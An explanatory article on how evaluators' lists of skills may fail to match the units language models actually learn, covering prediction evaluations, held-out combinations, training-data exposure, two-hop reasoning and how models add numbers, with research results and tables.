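# When an evaluator's list of skills does not match the units a model has learned

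## How tests with held-out skill combinations work, and what they assume

A language model may be able to name a film's director and to give a director's year of birth. The question "What is the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*?" needs both abilities. The director is Martin Scorsese, who was born in 1942. A tester can hold this question back, check each ability separately, and then use the question as a final test. Researchers have built many tests this way, mostly to study compositional generalisation, which is a system's ability to handle new arrangements of parts it has learned.

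The designer of such a test starts with a list of skills. An *evaluator's primitive* is a skill the designer treats as basic and already familiar to the model. Here the primitives are naming a film's director and giving a director's birth year. A *held-out combination* is a pairing of primitives the designer keeps out of the initial tests or the training data and uses only at the end. The *split* is the division of tasks into those used first and those held back.

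The film question comes from *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025), which tests models on 18 tasks of the form g(f(x)), where f might take a film to its director and g a director to a birth year. The paper measures the *compositionality gap*, which is how often a model gets the combined task wrong when it gets every step right separately. For Llama 3 (3B), a small open model, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. On a sample of four tasks, it fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 to 39% in the largest. It was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. These models are all old now, and the percentages are no guide to what current systems can do. But success on the separate steps did not guarantee success on the combined task, so how these models would do on the combined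 task still had to be predicted.

### Prediction evaluations

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a 2024 post for the research organisation GovAI, Alan Chan proposed testing how well people can predict a model's evaluation results. Developers test a model on a limited set of tasks before releasing it into a far wider range of circumstances, and it is often unclear how much the results imply about its behaviour after release. In a *prediction evaluation*, someone runs an initial set of evaluations on a model and gives the results to a *forecaster* (Chan's word is "actor"), who will often be the developer. The forecaster predicts the results of a second set, the test evaluations, without running them. The test evaluations are then run, and a judge grades the forecast against the results, so a forecaster who correctly predicts how a model will fail gets a good grade.

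Chan considers a regulator that must approve certain high-risk models before release. The developer submits a model along with its own test results. The regulator then builds new evaluations in the same category of task but with more varied inputs. It gives the developer a detailed description of each one in a monitored setting where nobody can run the evaluations on the model. For each evaluation, the developer predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed. A score near 50%, which is no better than chance, is evidence that the developer poorly understands how the model's behaviour generalises. The regulator might then ask for more extensive testing, or delay the release until the developer's predictions improve.

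The rules have to stop the forecaster from running the test and reporting the answer. Chan suggests limiting what the forecaster knows (for example, by giving only a rough description of the test evaluations or fewer initial results) and what the forecaster can do (by allowing less time, computing power or contact with the model). Limits that are too tight would make even a well-understood model impossible to predict. It is also unclear what score would count as good. One possible standard is beating a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size. Underestimating a dangerous ability does more harm than overestimating it, but penalizing underestimates more heavily would push developers to exaggerate.

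Chan is unsure whether the exercise is worth the effort. A developer that doubts its evaluations could run more of them instead. Hardly anyone might be able to predict such results well, and then the scores would barely distinguish forecasters who understand a model from those who don't.

### Why hold out combinations

The GovAI post leaves open how to choose the test evaluations, though it mentions more diverse inputs, different tools for the model to use, or different tasks altogether. Held-out skill combinations are one way to choose them. Their appeal is easiest to see in comparison with forecasts that don't require understanding a model or looking inside it. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes BenchPress, which estimates a newly released model's missing benchmark scores from one, five or ten known ones, using the pattern of scores among earlier models. *Anticipatory Evaluation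 of Language Models* (2025) uses even less information, with a language model predicting the score from a description of the benchmark. Exact scores remain hard to predict this way, but the forecasts carry some signal about which benchmarks will be harder.

A new combination removes some of this support. The forecaster knows that the model has each of the component skills, so the result should not depend on whether one is missing. If nobody has published other models' results on the combination, the forecaster cannot extrapolate from those either. The forecaster still needs to know how this model combines the skills, which is close to the understanding that prediction evaluations are meant to detect.

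Designers can borrow from existing splits. SCAN, from Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), and the later COGS hold out new arrangements of familiar words. *OMEGA* (2025) trains models on individual mathematical skills, then tests them on problems that need two of those skills and can't be solved by applying each one naively. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The researchers removed every solution of the shape A/B+C from the training set, along with four-number extensions such as A/(B+C)+D, and the model still came to produce these shapes. That is a good result if A/B+C was a new arrangement for the model as well as under the researchers' scheme for sorting solutions. The model's own computation might sort them quite differently.

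### The assumption behind the list

A language model is a neural network, a stack of *layers* that each take in long lists of numbers, transform them and pass the results on. The numbers that a particular input produces along the way are the network's *activations*. What each layer does depends on its weights, adjustable numbers that start out more or less random. Training makes many small corrections to the weights, each of which makes the network's output fit the *training data* (for a language model, mostly text) a little better. This process doesn't require a list of skills, and the network ends up with whatever internal parts the corrections happen to produce.

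A *learned unit* is a part of the model's computation that the model acquires and uses as one piece, and that changes as one piece. Tests with held-out combinations assume that the evaluator's primitives are learned units. If they are, a test of one primitive measures one unit, and a held-out question requires the model to combine two units it has not combined before.

Designers rarely argue for this assumption, which is usually built into their definitions. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, discuss a recent definition that calls behaviour compositional when a model that handles the "human-defined component parts" of an input also handles the whole. They object that nobody can judge whether a model has recombined anything without a clear definition of the parts and of the contexts in which they appeared during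 training. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, make a related complaint that skill lists written by people assign the same categories to every model, although two models need not organise the same data in the same way.

There are four ways the evaluator's list can relate to the units in a model.

A *match* is a case where each primitive corresponds to one learned unit. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They studied *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer, Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for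 California, the model answered Sacramento. An evaluator who lists "find the state a city is in" and "find the capital of a state" would therefore have an approximate match, but not an exact one, because the researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps.

A *merged unit* is one learned unit that covers what the evaluator counts as two or more primitives. The film question looks like an example. Khandelwal and Pavlick searched the activations of Llama 3 (3B) between reading the film's title and producing the year, and found no detectable sign of the director's name, even when the model answered correctly. In another task, which asks for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, they could clearly detect the English opposite at the intermediate stages. This suggests that the model had learned the direct link from film to year as a single fact, although the evaluator's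 list counts it as a combination.

A *divided primitive* is the reverse, one entry on the list that the model handles with several learned units. Most people would list adding two-digit numbers as one skill. Lindsey and colleagues report that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, another determines that it ends in 5, and the two together give 95. A skill can also be divided by context. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) imagine a network with separate machinery for arithmetic in calculus and arithmetic in physics. That kind of division seems more troublesome for a tester, because good arithmetic in calculus would be weak evidence of good arithmetic in physics.

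*Cross-cutting units* divide the tasks along different lines from the evaluator's primitives. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found that this feature was also active when the model filled in a table of astronomical observations and when it predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998, as expected if it was adding. A list with separate entries for addition, reading tables and formatting references would treat these three tasks as different skills. It would also treat 36 + 59 and 39 + 59 as the same skill, although their last digits depend on different features.

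These relations can change from one model to the next, and between tasks that look alike. Khandelwal and Pavlick included one task that adds 10 to a number and then doubles the result, and another that adds 100 and then doubles the result. The two tasks have the same structure, but whether the researchers could detect an intermediate result depended on which number the model had to add.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that training tends to produce units that don't match an evaluator's skills. Their ideal is a *unified factored representation*, which *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes as storing each regularity once, for reuse, and keeping independent factors apart. They hypothesise that conventional training usually splits concepts into redundant pieces and tangles unrelated ones together. Their evidence comes from comparing small networks that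 each draw a single picture. A network from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and a conventionally trained network produced the same image of a skull with radically different internals. How far this result carries over to large language models is an open question, but it does establish that perfect output is compatible with either kind of organisation. A high score on a primitive therefore cannot show that the model has learned that primitive as a unit.

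### Three meanings of "learned unit"

The examples above relied on different kinds of evidence, and "learned unit" has at least three working meanings to go with them.

In the behavioural sense, two tasks draw on one unit if a model's successes and failures on them go together, for instance if further training that improves one reliably improves the other. This is easy to check and requires only the model's answers, but the result depends on which tasks the tester thought to include. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules equally well. Under the first, a string is valid if it has as many closing as opening brackets. Under the second, the brackets must also nest properly. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On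 strings such as ")(", where the rules disagree, some networks followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule, and a few used a cruder shortcut based on the first bracket. Testing only on familiar strings would not have revealed that these networks had learned different things.

In the representational sense, a unit is something an observer can find in the activations, typically a direction. Each input's activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line through that space, and inputs differ in how far along it they fall. Kang and colleagues averaged a model's activations over each of 50,000 worked mathematics solutions and extracted the directions along which the solutions varied most. In Llama3-8B, the dominant direction ran from symbolic calculus to conceptual reasoning about discrete objects such as graphs. In Qwen2.5-3B, it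 ran from calculus to proofs about strategies in combinatorial games. A human list of mathematical topics probably wouldn't contain either contrast.

In the causal sense, a part of the network is a unit if changing it changes the behaviour in question and little else. The Dallas experiment comes close to meeting this standard, because suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected. Kang and colleagues added their directions to the activations while the model worked, which raised the rate of solved problems on a mathematics benchmark by up to 4.8%. This shows that the directions have some causal influence, but a gain in accuracy does not show that the intervention left other behaviour unchanged.

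A model can satisfy one of these meanings but not another. Vegner and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network learned a task built from hidden variables. Researchers could read the variables from the network's activations, so it had the parts in the representational sense, but it failed to use those representations when given unfamiliar combinations of the variables.

In the bracket experiment, Li and colleagues looked for attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, whose activity tracked whether a string broke the nesting rule. Networks that had such heads when tested on familiar strings usually followed the rule on unfamiliar ones. But when the researchers disabled the heads, they found that some types had made the networks less likely to follow the rule. That may not matter to a forecaster, because the heads predicted the networks'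 behavior well whether or not they caused it. Anyone who amplified those types to strengthen the rule, however, would have made the networks follow it less often.

Even two causal tests can give different locations for the same fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts in GPT-J, an early open model. To locate a fact, they scrambled the model's input for the subject's name, restored the original activations a few layers at a time, and measured how far the right answer recovered. They then rewrote the fact by editing the weights of a single layer, trying different layers in turn. If a fact were stored in one place, edits should have worked best where restoring the activations had helped most. But the correlation between the two was near zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) in the layer researchers normally edit. The choice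 of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the restoration results explained only another 0.1 percentage points. An evaluator who reports that a primitive is one unit "in the causal sense" therefore still has to name the intervention, whether or not the model has one true set of units.

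## When the held-out combination is not new to the model

A test designer can keep a combination out of the initial evaluations, but it may still be familiar to the model, which has already learned from a huge body of text. The model may have a merged unit that leads straight from the question to the answer, so it has nothing to combine. Or the training data may have contained the combination, perhaps many times. Exposure to a combination is probably a common cause of merged units, but researchers look for merged units inside the model and for exposure in the training data, and they often have access to only one of these.

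### Answers without an intermediate step

The clearest evidence of merged units comes from Khandelwal and Pavlick. Their tasks of the form g(f(x)) include factual recall (naming the capital of the country where a landmark stands), arithmetic, and string manipulation (dropping a word's last letter, then reversing the rest). They showed a model ten solved examples and a new input, without instructions, and took its immediate answer. They then looked for f(x) inside the model. If the model gets from a film to a year by first identifying the director, the director's name might be detectable partway through the computation.

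They used the *logit lens*. At each position in the text, a language model keeps a list of numbers, and every layer reads the list and adds to its values. After the last layer, a fixed part of the network converts the list into a score for every entry in the model's vocabulary, and the entry with the highest score is the model's prediction. The logit lens applies this conversion after each intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last.

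Khandelwal and Pavlick ranked the vocabulary by these early scores and recorded one divided by the rank of the intermediate result, which gives 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.01 for hundredth. They used the highest value across all layers and all positions from the input to the answer to measure how strongly the intermediate result appeared. Vocabulary entries are often fragments of words, so the first fragment of a name had to stand for the whole name. They therefore left out cases in which two of the relevant words began with the same fragment, such as "modern" and "moderno".

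As the first section described, Llama 3 (3B) showed a visible intermediate step when translating a word's opposite into Spanish (from "bogus" to "authentic" to "auténtico"), but not in the film task. The paper calls processing compositional if it has such a step and direct if it doesn't. Most examples clearly belonged to one kind, with 82% scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 on the measure. Nearly every film example was direct, and nearly every Spanish example was compositional.

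The arithmetic results were less clear. As noted earlier, adding 10 before doubling and adding 100 before doubling left different traces, and individual examples of the second task were spread fairly evenly between the two kinds. The designer's route from 922 is to add 100 and double the result, giving 2,044, but a model could also double first and then add 200. The researchers therefore searched for both possible intermediate results, 1,022 and 1,844. A skill list containing "add 100" and "double" describes only the first route.

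Khandelwal and Pavlick also found a good predictor of which kind of processing a model uses for a task. A model has two lists of numbers for each word, one that represents the word when the model reads it (the word's *embedding*) and one that the model uses to score the word as a possible output. For each task, the researchers looked for a single shift that, when added to the input's embedding, would give a result close to the answer's output numbers. They fitted the shift on 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better the shift worked, the weaker the trace of an intermediate result. Across tasks in Llama 3 (3B), the quality of the shift accounted for 65% of the variation in how compositional the processing was (r² = 0.65). For four other models, r² was between 0.61 and 0.75.

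The paper suggests that a model's primitives are whatever relations it has learned to represent well, and that it works in steps only for the rest. On this view, "film to director's birth year" is a primitive for Llama 3 (3B). The evidence is limited, because the correlation is based on the 12 tasks that the model solved often enough to analyse, and nobody changed the embeddings to see whether the processing changed too.

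An evaluator could not have spotted the difference from the scores. Accuracy was only weakly related to the kind of processing in Llama 3 (3B), with an r² of 0.22, although the r² reached 0.45 in OLMo 2 (13B), another open model. The difference should still affect how the model handles new questions. A model that looks up a film's director and then the director's birth year could reuse the second step with any new way of identifying a director, while a model that links the film directly to the year could not. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect compositional processing to generalise better for similar reasons, but they did not test this.

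### How far to trust a missing trace

The logit lens can detect only information that is already in a form the model's output stage can read, so it would miss the director's name if Llama 3 stored it in some other form. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a second method, which copies an activation into a separate run where the prompt consists of words repeated in pairs. The model tends to continue the pattern by repeating whatever the copied activation represents. Both methods found intermediate results in broadly the same tasks, but r² for the link with the shift fell from 0.65 to 0.30 with the second method. A newer technique, the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is meant to find whatever a model is ready to put into words, including intermediate steps of reasoning it doesn't write out, so it would be a natural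 way to recheck the film task.

The lens can also detect a word that plays no part in producing the answer. To check for this, Khandelwal and Pavlick intervened on pairs of tasks with the same first step, such as opposite-then-Spanish and opposite-then-German. They ran the German task on one word, copied the activation where that word's opposite was most visible, and pasted it into a run of the Spanish task on another word. On their measure of effect, the original Spanish answer lost 0.95, while the Spanish translation of the *other* word's opposite gained 0.20. So the pasted activation carried the opposite, and the model translated it. The German translation gained 0.24, so the activation also carried something of the German task.

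This is good evidence that the visible steps are real in the translation tasks. The effects were smaller for tasks that go from a product to its company and then to the company's chief executive or headquarters. The film task is not paired with another task that has the same first step, so the evidence for a merged unit there comes from the two decoding methods.

### Success on the steps and success on the whole

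The first section gave some of the paper's figures for the compositionality gap. The fuller set below comes from four tasks with 100 examples each.

| Models compared | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1B to 405B parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1B to 32B parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 (reasons before answering) | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini (reasons before answering) | 49% → 18% |

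Larger models had smaller gaps, but each increase in size helped less than the last, and the gap did not shrink between Llama 3 (70B) and the instruction-tuned 405B version. Part of the gap may exist because the questions gave no instructions, so the model had to work out the task from ten examples. When the researchers added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap fell faster with size and Llama 3 (70B) came much closer to closing it.

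The comparison across tasks is more worrying for a forecaster than the size of the gap. For each of the 18 tasks, Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often Llama 3 (3B) got every step right, and how often it got both every step and the whole right. The r² between these two shares was 0.00. This is striking because the second group of examples is a subset of the first, which would normally make the two shares rise and fall together. A *product forecast*, which multiplies a model's accuracies on the parts, would have had almost no useful information. Merged units could help explain this, since whether a model has learned a direct link from films to years is separate from how accurately it answers questions about directors and birthdays. But step-by-step processing also fails, since the intermediate result was often visible in examples where the model gave the wrong answer.

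### Real words stop being controlled

A combination can also be familiar because the model saw it during pretraining, a problem for held-out splits that researchers had recognised by 2022. COGS, one of the tests mentioned earlier, has a model translate English sentences into logical formulas. Its training set includes the word "hedgehog" in just one sentence, as the subject. The final test uses the word as an object, as in "The cat saw the hedgehog". This arrangement is new to a network trained only on COGS.

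*Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022) points out that a combination held out of the COGS training set may not be new to a pretrained model. T5, which had the best reported COGS score of any pretrained model at the time, had already trained on about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, which surely included sentences about someone seeing a hedgehog. The paper compares the problem to the "wug" test, in which a child sees a picture of an invented creature called a wug and has to name two of them. A child who says "wugs" must be applying a rule, whereas a child shown slugs could answer from memory.

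Kim and colleagues replaced the controlled words in two ways. In one version, they used invented strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that none of them occurred in T5's pretraining text. T5's score fell from 83% to between 64% and 69%. In the other, they added new entries to the model's vocabulary, with embeddings that had not been trained during pretraining, and the score fell to between 6% and 32%. They interpreted both drops as the amount by which earlier work had overestimated T5.

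Their control experiment makes this reading doubtful for the invented strings. They also tested the strings in the *familiar* position, where "hedgehog" had appeared in training, and T5 scored only 70% to 78%. It scored 74% to 80% on the comparable part of the held-out test. The strings were hard for T5 in both positions, and moving them to the new position did not lower its score.

With the new vocabulary entries, scores were lower in held-out positions (7% to 37%) than in familiar ones (38% to 79%). However, a small T5 with no pretraining scored 75% on the full held-out test in this version, against 28% for the same model with full pretraining. Pretraining seems to have made the network worse at handling embeddings from outside its vocabulary, so lost familiarity alone cannot explain the lower scores. The argument about control still holds for any pretrained model, but how much familiarity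 helped T5 is much less certain.

### Counting what the training data contained

A more direct approach is to count how often the combinations in a test occur in the pretraining data. Few people can do this for leading language models, because developers rarely publish the data. This has been easier with CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with captions, because several versions were trained on public datasets.

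In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) examined two standard collections of captioned photographs. They counted an item as a new combination if the model had seen each of its objects in pretraining but never all of them together. When the task was to find the right image for a caption, only 17% to 44% of items qualified, depending on the pretraining dataset, and the share generally fell as the dataset grew. When the task was to find the right caption for an image, 89% to 98% qualified, because photographs contain background objects that captions often leave out. The share of a test that is new to the model can therefore depend on details that its designer might not consider part of the split.

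In this study, CLIP found images about as well for new combinations of objects as for familiar ones, and was only slightly worse at finding captions for the new ones. Its success depended mainly on how often each object had appeared in pretraining, regardless of what it had appeared with.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, reached a less comfortable result. They scored pairs of words by *pointwise mutual information*:

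PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is how often a and b appear in the same caption, and p(a) × p(b) is how often they would if they were independent. A pair of common words that rarely appear together has a low PMI, so the measure separates the frequency of the pair from the frequency of its parts. The researchers generated 200,000 images that each showed an object for CLIP to identify and a second object. Accuracy rose with PMI (a correlation of 0.97) and was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of images by PMI than for the bottom 5%. Pasting a small picture of another object into a real photograph produced a similar pattern, with a gap of 10 points. The gap on generated images was only slightly smaller in the largest of four models (13.4 points) than in the smallest (14.8 points).

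The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Under the rule Wiedemer and colleagues used, a photograph of three objects counts as new even if every pair of them is common. People also tend to photograph things that belong together. Qu and Xie looked at pairs, including some very odd ones, and compared the extremes. "Never seen together" therefore covers both nearly familiar and strange combinations, and a forecaster who knows only that a combination was held out cannot tell which kind to expect.

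For language models, the best evidence comes from Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched that data for *semantic duplicates*, which are training items that share little wording with a test question but would teach a model to solve it. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, two programming benchmarks. The CodeForces figure is a minimum, because the search covered all the data from the later stages of training but only 1% of the pretraining data. Developers filter test questions out of their data, mostly by looking for matching text, but no single filter the researchers tried removed more than about 6.5% of the duplicates. Although the study examined whole problems rather than pairs of skills, a designer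 who searches the data for the exact wording of a held-out combination and finds nothing still has little evidence that the combination is new to the model.

Training on duplicates of some benchmark questions can also help a model answer other questions. The researchers trained models on rewordings of some items from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, mixed in at the rate they estimated for real training data (about 4 in 10,000). Accuracy on *other* MuSR items rose by 10 to 11 points. In the paper's larger experiments, related benchmarks mostly did not improve, which suggests that models were learning patterns specific to one benchmark rather than a general skill. The comparison for MuSR is weak, though, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark from the start.

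### Two-hop questions with the shortcuts removed

Counting shows that exposure is common, but not what a model would do without it. To find out, researchers have controlled what the model sees during training and tested it on *two-hop questions*, which chain two facts. Most of these experiments require an immediate answer. The task is much easier for a model that can write out its reasoning, because it can state the first fact and then read it back.

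Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained Llama 3 (8B), GPT-4o and two other models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. The models learned the individual facts and could usually say where Russ's spouse was born if they reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance. But when both facts appeared in the same training document, Llama 3 (8B) answered some of the questions correctly without it. The researchers suspect that this lets the model link Russ directly to the city, which would be a merged unit created by seeing the two facts together.

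These models could sometimes combine facts as well as remember them. Balesni and colleagues also taught Llama 3 (8B) invented facts that led to real ones, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and then asked who created that language. The model answered about 20% of such questions correctly without written reasoning. Nobody had published those answers, so it must have combined the facts. The researchers would have missed this ability if they had tested only invented facts, and could easily have exaggerated it if they had tested only real ones.

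In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled all of pretraining by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave facts such as the person's birthday, employer, friend and enemy. For some people, the training text also included two-hop statements, such as when a person's friend was born. The models then correctly answered up to 76% of two-hop questions about people from this group who had not appeared in the final question-answering stage. For people who appeared only in plain biographies, accuracy was 1% to 2% under all nine training recipes, even when the models recalled up to 97% of the single facts.

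The form of the exposure also mattered. Two-hop statements that named the friend did not help on their own, and only statements that left the name out did. This seems at odds with the benefit Balesni and colleagues found from putting two facts in one document, although their model was far larger and had already had ordinary pretraining. Until someone explains the difference, counting how often two facts occur together is at best a rough guide to exposure.

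A model can know two facts and still fail to combine them. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer network on made-up symbols. The network saw every fact on its own, but only some facts also appeared in two-hop examples. It learned to handle new pairings as long as the second fact had appeared in two-hop examples during training, even if the first had not. If the second fact had appeared only by itself, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long training continued.

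The lower layers produced the intermediate result correctly, so the failure came after that step. When the network answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it on. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up that fact themselves, which a two-hop question requires. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training the upper layers to look up the neglected facts from internal representations, without showing them any two-hop examples, and performance on the failing questions improved substantially. Running the same set of layers twice, so that the second pass could use what the first had found, also worked.

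This makes "new combination" ambiguous. The network can handle one pairing and fail on another, even though neither was in the training data, because of what else each pairing's second fact has appeared in. An evaluator who checks each fact with a direct question would see no difference between the two pairings.

These networks are tiny, and size matters, though perhaps not in a simple way. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test that puts all the facts in the prompt, so the model needs no stored knowledge. The prompt lists three people's birth years and matches each person with someone else born in the same year. The model must then give the birth year of one person from the second group. Guessing would score 33.3%. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50% at best, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers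 added 500 tokens of background text.

Much stronger models do better. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026) uses questions that chain facts unlikely to have appeared together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Greenblatt excluded phrases like "the 17th US president" because that phrase appears with Andrew Johnson's name so often that a model can treat it as another name for him. A question about the 17th president's birthday may therefore seem to need two hops when it needs closer to one.

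Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Newer models have since replaced all three. For Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the numbers from 1 to 300 were added after each question. These numbers contain no information about the answer but give the model more room to compute, and without them Opus 4 scored 17% and Gemini 3 Pro 46%. So even when a combination is probably new and the model knows both facts, to predict the score a forecaster would need to know a lot about how the question will be asked. The choice of facts also mattered. On a subset that Greenblatt judged to be better known, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%.

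## When a skill the evaluator calls simple is several things inside the model

An evaluator can count one skill where the model has several, which is the reverse of the error a merged unit causes. Addition is a good place to look for this error because almost anyone listing skills would enter "adding two numbers" as a single item, and several groups of researchers have studied how language models do it.

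### Guessing the carry

People who add on paper work from right to left, so they already know about any carry when they reach a column. A language model writes its answer from left to right. To add 147 and 255, it has to write the 4 in 402 first, and the 4 depends on a carry that starts in the units column and passes through the tens column.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models handle carries in addition by looking one digit ahead. To write a digit, the model adds up that column and predicts the carry from the next column to the right, ignoring everything further along. It predicts no carry if the two digits in the next column add up to 8 or less, and a carry of 1 if they add up to 10 or more. If they add up to 9, the carry depends on the columns further right, so the model picks 0 or 1 at random.

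The rule extends to sums of k numbers. Let t be the total of the digits in the next column, and let c_max be the largest carry that column could itself receive, which the paper takes to be 9k/10 rounded down. The model then picks at random between two values for the carry:

⌊t / 10⌋ and ⌊(t + c_max) / 10⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. When the two values are the same, there is nothing to guess.

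In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13. A carry from the units would make that 14, but the hundreds column receives 1 either way, so the model correctly starts its answer with 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9. A carry from the units makes that 10, so the answer starts with 4 if there is a carry and 3 if there isn't, and a model that ignores the units column can only guess which.

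The researchers first checked how much information about later digits is present when a model writes the first one. They used Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two small open models that write one digit at a time. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers used to identify a particular fact from a network's activations, on 4,500 two-number sums and tested them on another 500. Just before the model wrote the first digit, the probes could identify that digit with high accuracy. The probes were notably better at the second digit than at the third, which they identified less than 24% of the time in every layer (guessing would give about 10%). This fits a model that looks one digit ahead. But a probe, like the logit lens, can miss information stored in a form it cannot read, so the pattern of the models' errors is better evidence.

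To study the errors, the researchers wrote five sets of 100 sums, covering every way a carry can affect the first digit. The last two columns of the table below give each model's accuracy on that digit.

| Kind of sum | Example | Carry under the rule | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Units carry, tens do not | 236 + 125 = 361 | 0 | 100% | 99% |
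| Tens carry | 252 + 163 = 415 | 1 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 9, units carry | 246 + 155 = 401 | coin toss | 77% | 81% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | coin toss | 71% | 86% |

The models made nearly all their mistakes where the rule predicts them. The last row is the most informative because 256 + 142 involves no carrying, so a teacher sorting sums by difficulty would probably group it with 231 + 124.

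However, 71% to 86% is well above the 50% expected by chance. A fixed habit couldn't explain this, since a model that always assumed no carry would get every sum in the last row right and every sum in the row above it wrong. To do better than chance in both rows, a model needs some information about the units column. One-digit lookahead therefore seems to describe what these models do closely but not exactly.

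### What the rule predicts

Baeumel and colleagues use the rule to predict accuracy on the first digit. Two digits can add up to any of 19 totals, from 0 to 18, and only a total of 9 requires a guess. The expected accuracy is therefore (18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19, or 97.4%.

With four numbers, the carry into a column can be as large as 3, so more totals are ambiguous. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits add up to 28. The carry of 2 from the units column makes 30, but the tens digits alone don't determine whether to carry 2 or 3 into the hundreds. Nine of the 37 possible totals are ambiguous in this way (7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 and 29). If a model that ignores the units column carries correctly half the time on these totals and always on the other 28, its expected accuracy is (28 × 1 + 9 × 0.5) / 37, or 87.8%.

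These calculations treat every total as equally common, which is wrong for ordinary sums. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, but only one pair adds up to 18. If every digit is equally likely, 10 of the 100 possible pairs are ambiguous, and so are 3,000 of the 10,000 possible sets of four. The rule then predicts 95% for two numbers and 85% for four. The paper does not contain these two figures, so the table marks them as a separate calculation.

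| First-digit accuracy | Two numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, all totals equally common (the paper's figures) | 97.4% | 87.8% |
| Rule, all digits equally likely (own calculation) | 95% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B, with no example → one example in the prompt | 94.6% → 97.5% | 79.2% → 81.4% |
| Gemma-7B, with no example → one example in the prompt | 97.1% → 98.0% | 83.4% → 90.7% |

The paper describes the match for two numbers as almost exact and treats the rule as an upper limit on what the models can achieve. The match is looser with the second set of predictions. Gemma does better than the rule predicts on two numbers, as its results on the hard sums suggest, and with an example in the prompt it also does better on four. The rule still correctly predicts the direction of the change and roughly its size.

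"Can add two three-digit numbers" therefore covers two cases. In about 90% of random sums, the tens column alone determines whether there is a carry into the hundreds, and the models almost never get the first digit wrong. In the other 10%, the carry also depends on the ones column, and Mistral gets the first digit wrong about one time in four and Gemma about one time in six. An overall score of 97% does not show this difference. The hard cases are about three times as common in sums of four numbers, so an evaluator who moves from two numbers to four changes the mix of cases as well as the length of the sums.

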